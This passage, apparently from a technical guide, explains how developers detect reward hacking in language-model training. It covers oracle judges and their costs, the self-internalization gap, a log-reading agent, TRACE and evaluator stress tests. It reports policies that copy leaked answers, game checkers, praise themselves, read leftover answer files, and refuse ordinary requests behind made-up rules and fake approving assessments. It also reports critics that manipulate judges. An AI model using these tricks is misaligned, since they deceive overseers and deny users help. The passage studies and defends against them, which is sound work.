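Sending the judge one criterion at a time instead of the whole rubric can also multiply the cost several times. Mahmoud and colleagues describe both approaches. Their grading prompt covers a whole rubric in one call, but when they discuss the panel's cost, they count three calls for every pair of criterion and prompt. A sample of 500 of their prompts had 12,956 criteria, or about 26 each, so grading every criterion separately would turn 16,200 calls into about 420,000.

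Splitting the rubric across 26 calls need not raise the price 26-fold, because each call is shorter. Suppose the rubric takes up 1,000 of the 3,000 input tokens. The judge would read the other 2,000 tokens 26 times but write the same 1,500 tokens in total, and the run would cost about $3,900. If each short call cost as much as a full one, perhaps because the judge reasons from scratch every time, the run would cost $17,700. Scores from a single call and from separate calls agreed with medical experts almost equally well, so there is little reason to pay for separate calls.

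Each medical run with the 7-billion-parameter policy used 16 H100 processors for about a day and a half. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that is about $1,700, so the panel would add 40% to the cost of training. The 32-billion-parameter run used 32 processors for about four days, or about $9,200, so the panel would add only 7%. The oracle's price depends on the length of the answers, not the size of the policy, so the check is cheapest relative to training for the largest models.

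### Time, people and outside providers

Generating the 300 monitoring answers takes little time. A training step in the medical runs produced about 2,100 answers, so the monitoring answers take a fraction of one step's generation time, plus the time to load the checkpoint.

The delay in getting scores can matter more than their price. Those runs took about 4.5 minutes per step. With 50 calls running at once and 30 seconds per call, the 900 calls of one pass take 9 minutes, or two training steps. If a provider instead returns the scores a day later, perhaps at a lower price, the policy will have trained for more than 300 further steps. A cheap but slow service therefore suits rescoring old answers better than monitoring a live run.

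Software agents cost more to judge because the judge has to read everything the agent did. With a transcript of 100,000 tokens, a call costs 43 cents instead of 4.2 cents, and the 18 passes cost about $7,000. Shortening the transcripts saves money but can remove the action the agent used to hack the reward.

Expert time can cost more than all of this. To test the oracle before the run, experts would mark 300 answers on 26 criteria each, which takes 32.5 hours at 15 seconds per criterion. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $3,250, almost five times as much as running the oracle. Reading 60 answers after an alarm, at five minutes each, would cost another $500.

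Using a commercial judge also means sending its provider the prompts and answers, which may include patient records, a customer's code or the output of an unreleased model. The developer needs to know how long the provider keeps this data, whether it may train on it, and whether the contract allows this use. Running an open-weight judge on the developer's own machines avoids the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was accurate enough to serve as the judge, provided it doesn't also supply the reward.

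### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, called the self-internalization gap. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble the ones it would write if it could read the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the program puts the rubric into the policy's system prompt, with an instruction to follow the criteria without mentioning them. The policy writes 10 answers to each of 300 prompts. The program then calculates how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in view and without it. With $\ell^{\text{rubric}}$ and $\ell^{\text{plain}}$ the average log-probability per token in the two cases, the gap over $N$ prompts and $K$ answers to each is

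$$\Delta(t) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{plain}}(o_{i,j}) - \ell^{\text{rubric}}(o_{i,j})\right]$$

where $o_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th answer to prompt $i$. If an answer averages −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, it contributes −0.3. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write unaided what it would write with the rubric.

The comparison makes sense because the policy writes much better answers when it is given the rubric. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's scores for answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while its scores for ordinary answers never exceeded 0.38. The starting model already scored 0.75 with the rubric. Because the scores with the rubric stayed high and fairly steady, changes in the gap mostly reflect changes in the ordinary answers.

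Within each of the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score. Some of this correlation is expected, since any two curves that rise for most of a run will correlate strongly. The timing of the peak is a harder test, and in every run the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With both weak verifiers, the gap peaked in mid-training and then levelled off or reversed while the training reward kept climbing, whereas with both strong verifiers it kept moving towards zero until the end.

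The signal also worked for larger policies in the medical setting. For the 14-billion-parameter policy, the signal and the panel score both peaked at step 200. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the signal peaked at step 325, 75 steps before the panel score. Across the three policy sizes, the checkpoint chosen by this signal was at most 0.13% below the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for the checkpoint chosen by the training reward. These results come from single runs of one model family, and a developer can recognise a peak only after training has passed it.

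Answer length doesn't seem to explain the result. Answers grew 2.8-fold in medicine and 1.6-fold in science under the strong verifiers, and even more under the weak ones. If longer, rubric-shaped answers were enough to close the gap, it should have closed most under the weak verifiers.

The method needs a rubric and access to the policy's token probabilities, and it can't detect a fault that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. The method also doesn't identify which trick the policy is using. Each check takes 3,000 answers, about as many as one and a half training steps produced in those runs.

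### An agent that reads the training log

Finding the trick itself requires comparing answers from different stages of training. Wang and colleagues, who built the CHERRL environment, used a language-model agent to do this. The agent reads a copy of the log with the training step, prompt, answer, rubric and training reward, but cannot see the clean score or the added bias.

The agent can open any training step, run standard checks for known biases, write its own Python analyses, and keep a list of hypotheses. In successful runs, it starts by comparing early and late answers. Once it suspects a shortcut, it counts how often the shortcut appears at a few widely spaced steps, then looks more closely at the stretch where the count rises. It then reports the step where the shortcut began, with evidence, or ends without an alert if no hypothesis holds up.

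Wang and colleagues compared the agent with Claude Code (Anthropic's general coding agent) and with fixed monitors on the six runs whose onsets they had already dated. A fixed monitor reads three answers, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and can't choose where to look next. The table gives the average error in steps for runs where a detector raised an alert, and the average distance outside the reference interval.

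| Detector | Runs missed | Average error | Outside interval | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent (Qwen3.5-plus) | 0 of 6 | 20 | 2 | $0.05 |
| Log-reading agent (Qwen3.5-397B) | 0 of 6 | 28 | 3 | – |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 of 6 | 33 | 13 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 0 of 6 | 45 | 14 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 0 of 6 | 46 | 37 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 0 of 6 | 70 | 55 | $0.46 |
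| Fixed monitor | 3 of 6 | 72 | 57 | $0.003 |
| Fixed monitor, shown the reward | 3 of 6 | 100 | 85 | $0.003 |

Both fixed monitors missed all three runs on health questions. In one of the other runs, they raised the alarm 146 and 188 steps before the onset, so they almost certainly hadn't found the shortcut that later took over. Showing the monitor the training reward didn't help. Comparing the log-reading agent with Claude Code running the same Qwen model suggests that the search procedure accounts for much of the difference.

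The agent used about 1.7 million tokens per run, which cost only 5 cents because token prices were very low. At the $4 per million tokens assumed above, a run would cost nearly $7, still less than a fifth of the cost of one panel pass.

The test was easier than live monitoring because the agent worked on finished logs, where it could compare early hacking with its later form, and because every run contained one added bias that left visible traces in the text. Since all six runs contained hacking, the test couldn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a run without it.

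A person also needs to review each alert. In the run where the policy learned to praise itself on health questions, one version of the agent dated the onset to within a step but wrongly attributed it to a formatting template. In an exploratory trial with a different model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116. The method is worst at detecting answers that keep the same style while their content gets worse, such as a familiar sentence with a wrong dose, because the agent has no better judge of content to compare with.

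### Reward from unfinished reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a policy that has found a shortcut may not need that reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a method that uses this to detect hacks that the reasoning conceals. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the policy to answer immediately, and scores the answer with the training reward. For mathematics, it samples five answers at each cut and averages their rewards.

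The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. Suppose the policy answers after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. An honest solution might earn average rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, which gives an area of 0.30. A policy that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an area of 0.93. A response counts as a hack if its score is higher than the starting model's average.

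The researchers planted loopholes in the experiments. In one experiment, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number, and a policy learned to do the sum correctly and then put a minus sign in front of the result. A model reading only that policy's reasoning would find almost nothing wrong.

When every training problem in mathematics had a leaked answer, TRACE reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of nearly 1, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the model scored below 0.1. TRACE stayed above 0.8 in mathematics when only a quarter of the problems had leaked answers.

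The most useful result for monitoring is that the average TRACE score rose sharply when hacking began and stayed flat in an honest run. Reasoning length and KL divergence changed in much the same way in both runs, so a developer who watched only those two would have had no warning.

TRACE can't be used on a policy that writes no reasoning. One of the small coding policies stopped reasoning as part of its hack, and the researchers had to leave it out. Multiple-choice questions are also unsuitable, because a model can often guess the answer before reasoning. A policy that keeps reasoning long after reaching the answer will look like it is hacking. If the starting model already hacks, the threshold will be too high.

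With 300 answers, 10 cuts per answer and five samples at each cut, one TRACE check needs 15,000 scores. That is practical if a program compares numbers, but a rubric judge would need 15,000 calls, against 900 for a panel pass. TRACE therefore fits mathematics and code best. A policy that gets high scores from a rubric judge by padding its answers may also need as much reasoning as an honest one, in which case its TRACE score wouldn't rise.

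### Testing the judge with edited answers

If the reward comes from a rubric judge or a preference model, the stress tests that help explain a gap can also run at every checkpoint. The evaluator stress test in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, by Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), makes five versions of each answer with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. It makes another five in which the format stays and the wording changes. The judge scores them all. With $\Delta_{\text{format}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ the average drop in score after each kind of edit, and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero, the test calculates

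$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}} + \epsilon}$$

and flags the answer if $G$ exceeds a threshold, set at 0.6 in the main experiments. If a score of 8.0 drops to 7.0 after format edits and to 7.6 after content edits, $G$ is 0.71.

The formula has two weaknesses. The paper describes $G$ as lying between 0 and 1, but that fails when an edit raises the score. In the paper's example of format exploitation, the drops are 0.31 and −0.12, which gives $G = 1.6$. The second weakness is that the content edits are mostly paraphrases that have to keep the original meaning, so a good judge should give them the same score. Plotting the two drops separately is safer, as is using content edits that do damage, such as deleting a necessary step.

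Akter and colleagues tested their full detector on 1,200 human-labelled examples. The detector combines the stress test with a check of the reasoning and a tracker of how well the judge's scores still correlate with human ones. They report 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, but these figures match the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. The average across all eight is 72% precision and 76% recall.

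The detector warned of a problem a median of three checkpoints before people noticed that the answers had got worse, and it increased compute by 2.1%. People also spent about 25 minutes per ten-checkpoint run checking edits. The correlation tracker contributed to the early warning, so the stress test can't account for all of it.

The stress test alone caught 76% of hacks that depended on format. It caught only 14% of confident false statements, 12% of cases where the model just agreed with the user, and 18% of invented citations, because changing the layout doesn't affect them. The correlation tracker caught 67% to 71% of these three kinds of hack, but it needs human scores for comparison, which a developer without a panel or experts doesn't have.

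### Estimating hacks that are still rare

All these signals work only when hacking is common enough to show up in ordinary samples. The research group EleutherAI tried to detect it earlier. They trained a copy of the model on dishonest solutions to coding problems, then started the original model's reasoning with the opening words of the copy's reasoning. They counted how often the original went on to cheat, and weighted each case by how likely the original was to produce those opening words on its own.

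At the earliest checkpoint, the method estimated the rate of cheating at 3 in a billion, when it was about 3 in 10,000. This was partly because most early exploits came from innocent-looking reasoning, which the borrowed openings didn't imitate. The trend was more useful, and after a few checkpoints it perfectly distinguished between exploits the model would learn and exploits it wouldn't. EleutherAI calls this result inconclusive because the task was mostly to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models trained on ordinary data. The researchers also used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, and they knew in advance which exploits to look for. The method is still a research idea and doesn't yet justify skipping an oracle pass.

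### A two-stage schedule

A developer can combine a few fixed panel passes with cheap signals that trigger extra ones. The table shows what this schedule would cost for the 450-step run with a rubric reward, assuming that the training judge costs a twentieth as much per call as a panel member, as in the runs of Yang and colleagues, and that rewriting an answer costs the same as judging it with the training judge.

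| Check | When | Amount of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full panel, fixed | Step 0 and every 75 steps | 7 passes | $265 |
| Self-internalization gap | Every 25 steps | 54,000 answers | about $90 |
| Log-reading agent | Every 50 steps | 15 million tokens | $60 |
| Stress test on 50 answers | Every 50 steps | 4,500 edits, each scored once | $19 |
| Full panel, triggered | After a warning | Up to 4 passes | up to $151 |

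The total is $434 if no warnings trigger an extra pass and $585 if four do. A panel pass at step 0 and every 25 steps would cost $718. The saving is small for a chat model, so a team without the staff to maintain three extra tools may reasonably prefer the simpler schedule.

The developer should write down the triggers for an extra pass before the run. These could be the self-internalization gap moving away from zero at two successive checks, the log-reading agent reporting a shortcut, or the judge's sensitivity to format rising well above its value at step 0. The triggers can be sensitive because a needless pass costs only $38. If a fifth of the 18 checks set one off by mistake, the extra cost would be about $136. When a warning proves right, the developer can use the remaining passes to score checkpoints saved before it and find out when the decline began.

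The fixed passes have to go ahead even if none of the cheap signals triggers. A policy that learned to state false facts confidently, in its usual style and within the rubric, might not trigger any of them. The developer would then wait up to 75 steps for the next panel score instead of 25, which is the main drawback of the cheaper schedule.

The two-stage schedule saves more when each panel pass is expensive. With transcripts of 100,000 tokens, a pass costs $387, and checking every 25 steps would cost about $7,350. The two-stage schedule needs 7 to 11 passes, or $2,700 to $4,260. Its first stage would have to change, because sampling 3,000 complete agent runs for the self-internalization gap would use up much of the saving. The log-reading agent is the better first stage for agent runs, and TRACE can be added if a program checks the results.

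## When the oracle misses the problem

Every check described so far depends on the oracle rejecting something that the training judge accepts. If both judges accept the same bad answer, their scores rise together, and neither a larger sample nor more frequent passes will reveal the problem.

Splitting each judge's score into real quality, $q$, and bias, $B$, as before, shows why. Leaving out noise, the reward gap is

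$$G = (q + B_{\text{train}}) - (q + B_{\text{oracle}}) = B_{\text{train}} - B_{\text{oracle}}$$

Subtracting one score from the other cancels out true quality, so the gap measures only the difference between the two judges' errors. If the plot shows both scores rising by 0.20, quality may have risen by 0.20, or it may have fallen by 0.10 while both judges' biases grew by 0.30.

### A trick that fools both judges

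Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They had a gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, score about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict these scores. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges learned by imitating the gold judge's reasoning, and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.

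Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters were trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge served as the oracle, scoring the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts during training.

Training with judges that scored immediately led to ordinary reward hacking. Most policies reached the maximum reward of 9 while their gold scores fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, but no judge size prevented the fall, and neither did a KL penalty.

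With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the training reward and the gold score both rose. The gold score climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. From the plot alone, these runs looked successful. But when the researchers read 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy, they found the same trick throughout. The policy refused an ordinary request, made up a rule that forbade it, and added text that looked like an assessment approving the refusal. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even though its prompt already contained rules against manipulation. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target the trick, but the judge still missed it.

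The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with a baseline model's in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Among other things, it invented extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The policies that started from Qwen models did less well on the benchmark, so not every policy learns a trick this effective.

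The table compares several of the training judges. Agreement with the gold judge is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold score by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, immediate score | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14 billion, immediate score, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Falls |
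| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Very high |

Two judges with almost the same agreement on a fixed test set (86.0 and 85.9) led to opposite results. The outcome depended on whether the judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, not on test-set agreement. A judge that learned this way may have inherited the gold judge's blind spots, so training against it would have been close to training against the oracle.

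That can't be the whole explanation, because the trick also fooled GPT-4.1. Training against a judge that is harder to fool may leave only the tricks that fool good judges in general. Wang found some support for this with much smaller models. Tricks that policies learned against Qwen judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters also partly fooled a Llama judge, while tricks learned against a 1.5-billion-parameter judge hardly fooled it. If this holds more widely, a better training judge removes the tricks that the oracle would have caught but leaves some that the oracle would miss.

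A large oracle isn't safe either, since a policy with 8 billion parameters fooled a judge with 120 billion. Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on adversarial answers, updating their prompts and combining several judges, but they didn't test these remedies. Simpler checks would have worked in their runs. A person reading a handful of answers would have noticed that the policy was refusing harmless requests, and a program that counted refusals would have caught the problem too. The sudden acceleration was also a clue, so a jump in the oracle score deserves as much attention as a fall, particularly late in a run. An oracle that has labelled data for the training judge is no longer independent of that judge, even if the training program never calls the oracle.

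### A rubric with something missing

Two judges can also apply a rubric correctly and still miss a decline if the rubric doesn't mention what got worse. This seems to have happened in the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with their strong verifier, where the training reward and the panel's score stayed close together. Three frontier judges mostly preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric, but they mostly preferred the starting model when they didn't use it.

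The table shows the average ratings they gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column comes from a repeat of the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
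| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is the mix of criteria in the rubrics. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by type. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble.

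After training, answers met 42.5% of the criteria that required them to contain something, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria about errors and unwanted content, down from 51.6%. Safety disclaimers had the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the judges' safety rating didn't improve.

To separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the prompt, the researchers compared answers to the same prompt across checkpoints. Answers that met more of the "contain something" criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of their claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). So the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. The judges rated factual correctness by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more, so a longer answer with the same error rate gets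 a lower rating. Part of the fall in factual correctness may therefore reflect the fall in conciseness.

These are correlations. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest repeating the run with more weight on errors to see if the decline goes away, but nobody has done this. The HealthBench comparison fits their explanation, since HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to errors and unwanted content, and the decline there was much smaller. But HealthBench also has different prompts, and the policy's answers grew less on them.

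It is also unclear whose verdict to trust. No people compared the two models' answers. Each of the three judges preferred the starting model on 68% to 73% of prompts, so the result doesn't depend on any one of them, but all three had the same instructions. The prompt without the rubric told them to pay special attention to factual errors, while a patient might well want the more complete answer.

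A stronger training verifier reduced the problem but did not remove it. In medicine, the overall rating given without a rubric fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. An outside benchmark, HealthBench, would not have revealed the remaining decline in medicine, because its score rose by almost half in the strong-verifier run. HealthBench's rubrics also mostly list things to include.

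The comparison without the rubric is therefore worth repeating every few checkpoints. A reversal is a reason to ask experts, but it doesn't prove that the run has failed. If the experts agree that the answers have got worse, the rubric needs criteria for the problems the judges identified.

### A shared taste for style

Judges can also share a preference for a particular style. The CHERRL experiments of Wang and colleagues suggest this, because a planted bias caused damage that mostly did not show up in the scores on one popular benchmark. The table gives the scores of the policies trained to follow instructions. IFBench tests instruction following, and Arena-Hard uses language models to grade answers.

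| Policy | IFBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Trained without added bias | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Trained with bias towards particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Trained with bias towards self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Trained with bias towards a format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The policy that learned to praise itself lost a quarter of its IFBench score but got the highest Arena-Hard score in the table. Among the policies trained on health questions, those that exploited particular words or a tone did worse on HealthBench than the policy trained without a bias. They still scored 10.5 and 10.7 on Arena-Hard, also slightly above the starting model.

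Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge favors the habits these policies learned, but they didn't test this, and there are simpler explanations. Arena-Hard covers different tasks, on which the policies may have lost little. All the scores are also close to 10, so a difference of one or two points may be noise. The pattern also didn't hold everywhere. Self-praise on health questions lowered the Arena-Hard score to 8.5, and WritingBench scores fell in every biased run. The results are better evidence against relying on a single general benchmark than for a preference shared by all judges.

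The editing test used to find the cause of a gap can also show whether the oracle shares a bias with the training reward. If adding a habit to ordinary answers raises the oracle's score, the oracle can't be used to monitor that habit, and a text search has to count it instead.

### Evidence that isn't in the answer

If an oracle reads only the final answer, its score doesn't reflect how the policy arrived at that answer. In early test runs described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents could read files left in their workspaces from earlier evaluations, and some found the expected answers there and used them. Across six test suites, the affected runs all scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

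An oracle can miss reward hacking even when it judges the submitted answers accurately. Here the answers match the reference, so the oracle is right to accept them, but it doesn't detect that the agent cheated. Hidden tests of the final result would also pass. A milder version of the problem occurs when chat models cite sources, because an oracle without access to a source can judge only whether the citation looks plausible.

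Giving the oracle the full record of the agent's actions helps but costs more, as calculated in the previous section. Rerunning some of the tasks in a clean workspace with no access to old results is cheaper and more reliable. If the score drops from 100% to 60%, the developer has found the leak without having to spot it in a transcript.

### A policy that outgrows its judges

In published experiments, oracles are usually more capable than the policies they score. But a developer training the most capable model available has no stronger model to use as an oracle. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), expect this to become normal, with current AI systems supplying the reward for the next generation. The oracle would then be from about the same generation as the training judge, and both might accept a flawed argument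 because neither could find the flaw.

A team at Google DeepMind trained policies on competition mathematics with a language-model judge. The team kept the known answers out of training and used them to measure accuracy. In every setup they tried, the judge's reward rose steadily, while accuracy soon peaked and then fell. They hypothesise that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it.

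The researchers tried to help the judge with debate, in which one model proposes a solution, a second model criticises it, and the judge reads both before deciding whether the solution is right. Criticism makes the judge's task easier, because checking a specific objection takes less skill than finding it. With debate, accuracy peaked higher than with the judge alone and then levelled off instead of falling. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy with the judge alone and the best accuracy from training on the known answers.

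The critic also learned to manipulate the judge by using capital letters and bold type and by demanding that it reject the solution. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs that had no limit on the length of the critic's visible output. The limit prevented this but may cut off some valid objections. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate works only if both models try to win, and two models that were already misaligned could collude.

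When scoring checkpoints, a developer could also have a critic model list possible faults before the oracle gives its score. The experiments tested debate as a training method, so we don't know whether it helps with monitoring. If a program can check parts of a task, such as a calculation or a quotation, those parts don't need a judge as capable as the policy.

### An oracle that makes too many decisions

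A developer who keeps using the oracle to choose checkpoints and revise the reward is gradually optimising for it, as an earlier section noted.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used an oracle in exactly this way, as a deliberate method for saving on expert labels. In one of their two tasks, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert, and a prompted copy of Qwen3-8B supplied the training reward. The procedure with rubrics ran in a loop:

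1. The expert grades a sample of stories and explains its grades.
2. A strong model uses the grades and explanations to write 20 candidate grading prompts, and the program keeps the three whose scores correlate best with the expert's.
3. The policy trains on the combined score from these prompts for 50 steps.
4. The expert grades 100 new stories. If its average has fallen by a standard deviation or more, the loop starts again with new grading prompts. Otherwise training continues.

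The first round of new prompts brought most of the benefit. In later rounds, the policy quickly over-optimised the revised reward too. Even after revision, the correlation between the reward and the expert's scores generally stayed below its level at step 0. In the experiments that only changed the prompt, the researchers used most of their expert grades to detect over-optimisation and choose between rewards. Fine-tuning the reward model on the expert's explanations worked much better, recovering 80% to 100% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores.

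However, Ye and Benton also used the expert's score to decide when to stop, which rewards to keep and how well the method had worked. If the expert has odd tastes in fiction, a policy that learned them would count as improved. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100, but with further training the policy collapsed into repeating itself. Ye and Benton had to use the degree of collapse to decide where to cut off the run, so even in this baseline the expert's score wasn't enough to define the best policy.

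Using the oracle repeatedly causes two kinds of error, which need different remedies. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a reward that are all equally good, and the oracle's average for each has an independent error of 0.017. The best of the ten will look about 0.026 better than it is. Scoring it on the reserve of unused prompts corrects this. Now suppose the oracle's biases also raise some versions' scores more than others, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest scorer will then tend to be a version that the biases favor, and new prompts won't reveal this because the oracle has the same biases on every prompt.

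To remedy the bias, the developer can keep a second oracle out of these choices and use it only once, for the final decision. Ideally, this oracle relies on human experts or an outcome test. It also helps to record how many decisions have depended on the main oracle, because its scores are still fairly good evidence after the developer has used them to choose one checkpoint, but not after 30 revisions of the reward.

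### Which remedies are worth the effort

Rotating the oracle between checkpoints, or replacing it halfway through, gives only limited protection against shared mistakes, because errors are correlated even across model families. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that generates and checks labels for online shopping, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula for the effective number of judges, adding prompts for models of one family could never give the equivalent of more than 1.9 independent judges, and adding families could never give more than 2.9.

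Adding judges from new families therefore helps more than adding new prompts, but neither removes the errors that judges share. Hossain and colleagues reached the same conclusion with ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Kohli tested a panel of nine judges on roughly 1,000 items and found that all nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. No judge in the rotation would detect a policy that exploited those items.

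Rotation also means rescoring the saved answers with every judge, as after any change of oracle.

Human audits are more useful, provided that people read answers that both judges rate highly, where shared mistakes would be found. The usual procedure after an alarm is to read answers on which the judges disagree, which would skip these. The developer can sample 60 answers from those in the top tenth on both scores, put each next to the starting model's answer to the same prompt, and ask an expert which is better without saying which model wrote which. If none of the 60 contains a trick, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such answers contain one, assuming the expert would recognise it. Rarer tricks need the larger samples described earlier.

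People can be fooled too, like the crowdworkers who preferred answers with dead web links. An audit is much more useful if the expert has time to follow the links and check the claims.

Outcome tests are the best remedy where they exist, because an answer's style doesn't affect whether it matches a stored answer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes one such test. Every 10 steps, the policy answers 100 problems twice. The test measures the share of answers that use a particular trick, are wrong according to the stored answer and still get the judge's approval. It subtracts the share at step 0 so that the judge's original mistakes don't count as hacking. To check the measurement, the researchers also trained a policy against a judge deliberately made to accept any answer without the usual box around the final result. The policy began exploiting this flaw at step 150, after about 300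 such answers had won approval. Another policy trained against the same judge wrote only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the flaw.

Even a run on open-ended tasks can include an outcome test. In a medical run, for instance, 50 of the 300 monitoring prompts could be cases with a confirmed diagnosis. The policy might behave well on these cases and pad its answers elsewhere, so good results on them are weak evidence about style. But if accuracy on them falls while both judges' scores rise, the developer knows that the judges are missing a problem.

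For most runs, the best use of limited time is to include some prompts with known answers from the start, run a small comparison without the rubric, and have an expert read highly rated answers before release. Rotating judges is the lowest priority because it takes the most effort for each shared mistake it is likely to catch.

### What agreement between the curves rules out

If the two curves rise together, most of the gain can't be coming from mistakes that the training judge makes and the oracle doesn't. The labelled test from before the run helps estimate how much of the gain could come from such mistakes. Suppose the oracle rejected 80% of the training judge's wrong credits in that test. If a 0.20 rise in the training reward had come entirely from wrong credits like these, the gap would have widened by 0.16. If it widened by only 0.02, they account for about 0.025 of the rise, or at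 most 0.07 after allowing for a margin of error of 0.034.

The remaining 0.13 or more is either real improvement or the result of tricks that weren't in the labelled test. Tricks are a more likely explanation when the two judges can fail in similar ways. A trick is unlikely to fool both a rubric judge and a program that checks diagnoses, but it is much more likely to fool two language models that use the same rubric. In the runs of Liu and colleagues, tricks that fooled both models could account for the whole late rise in the gold score.
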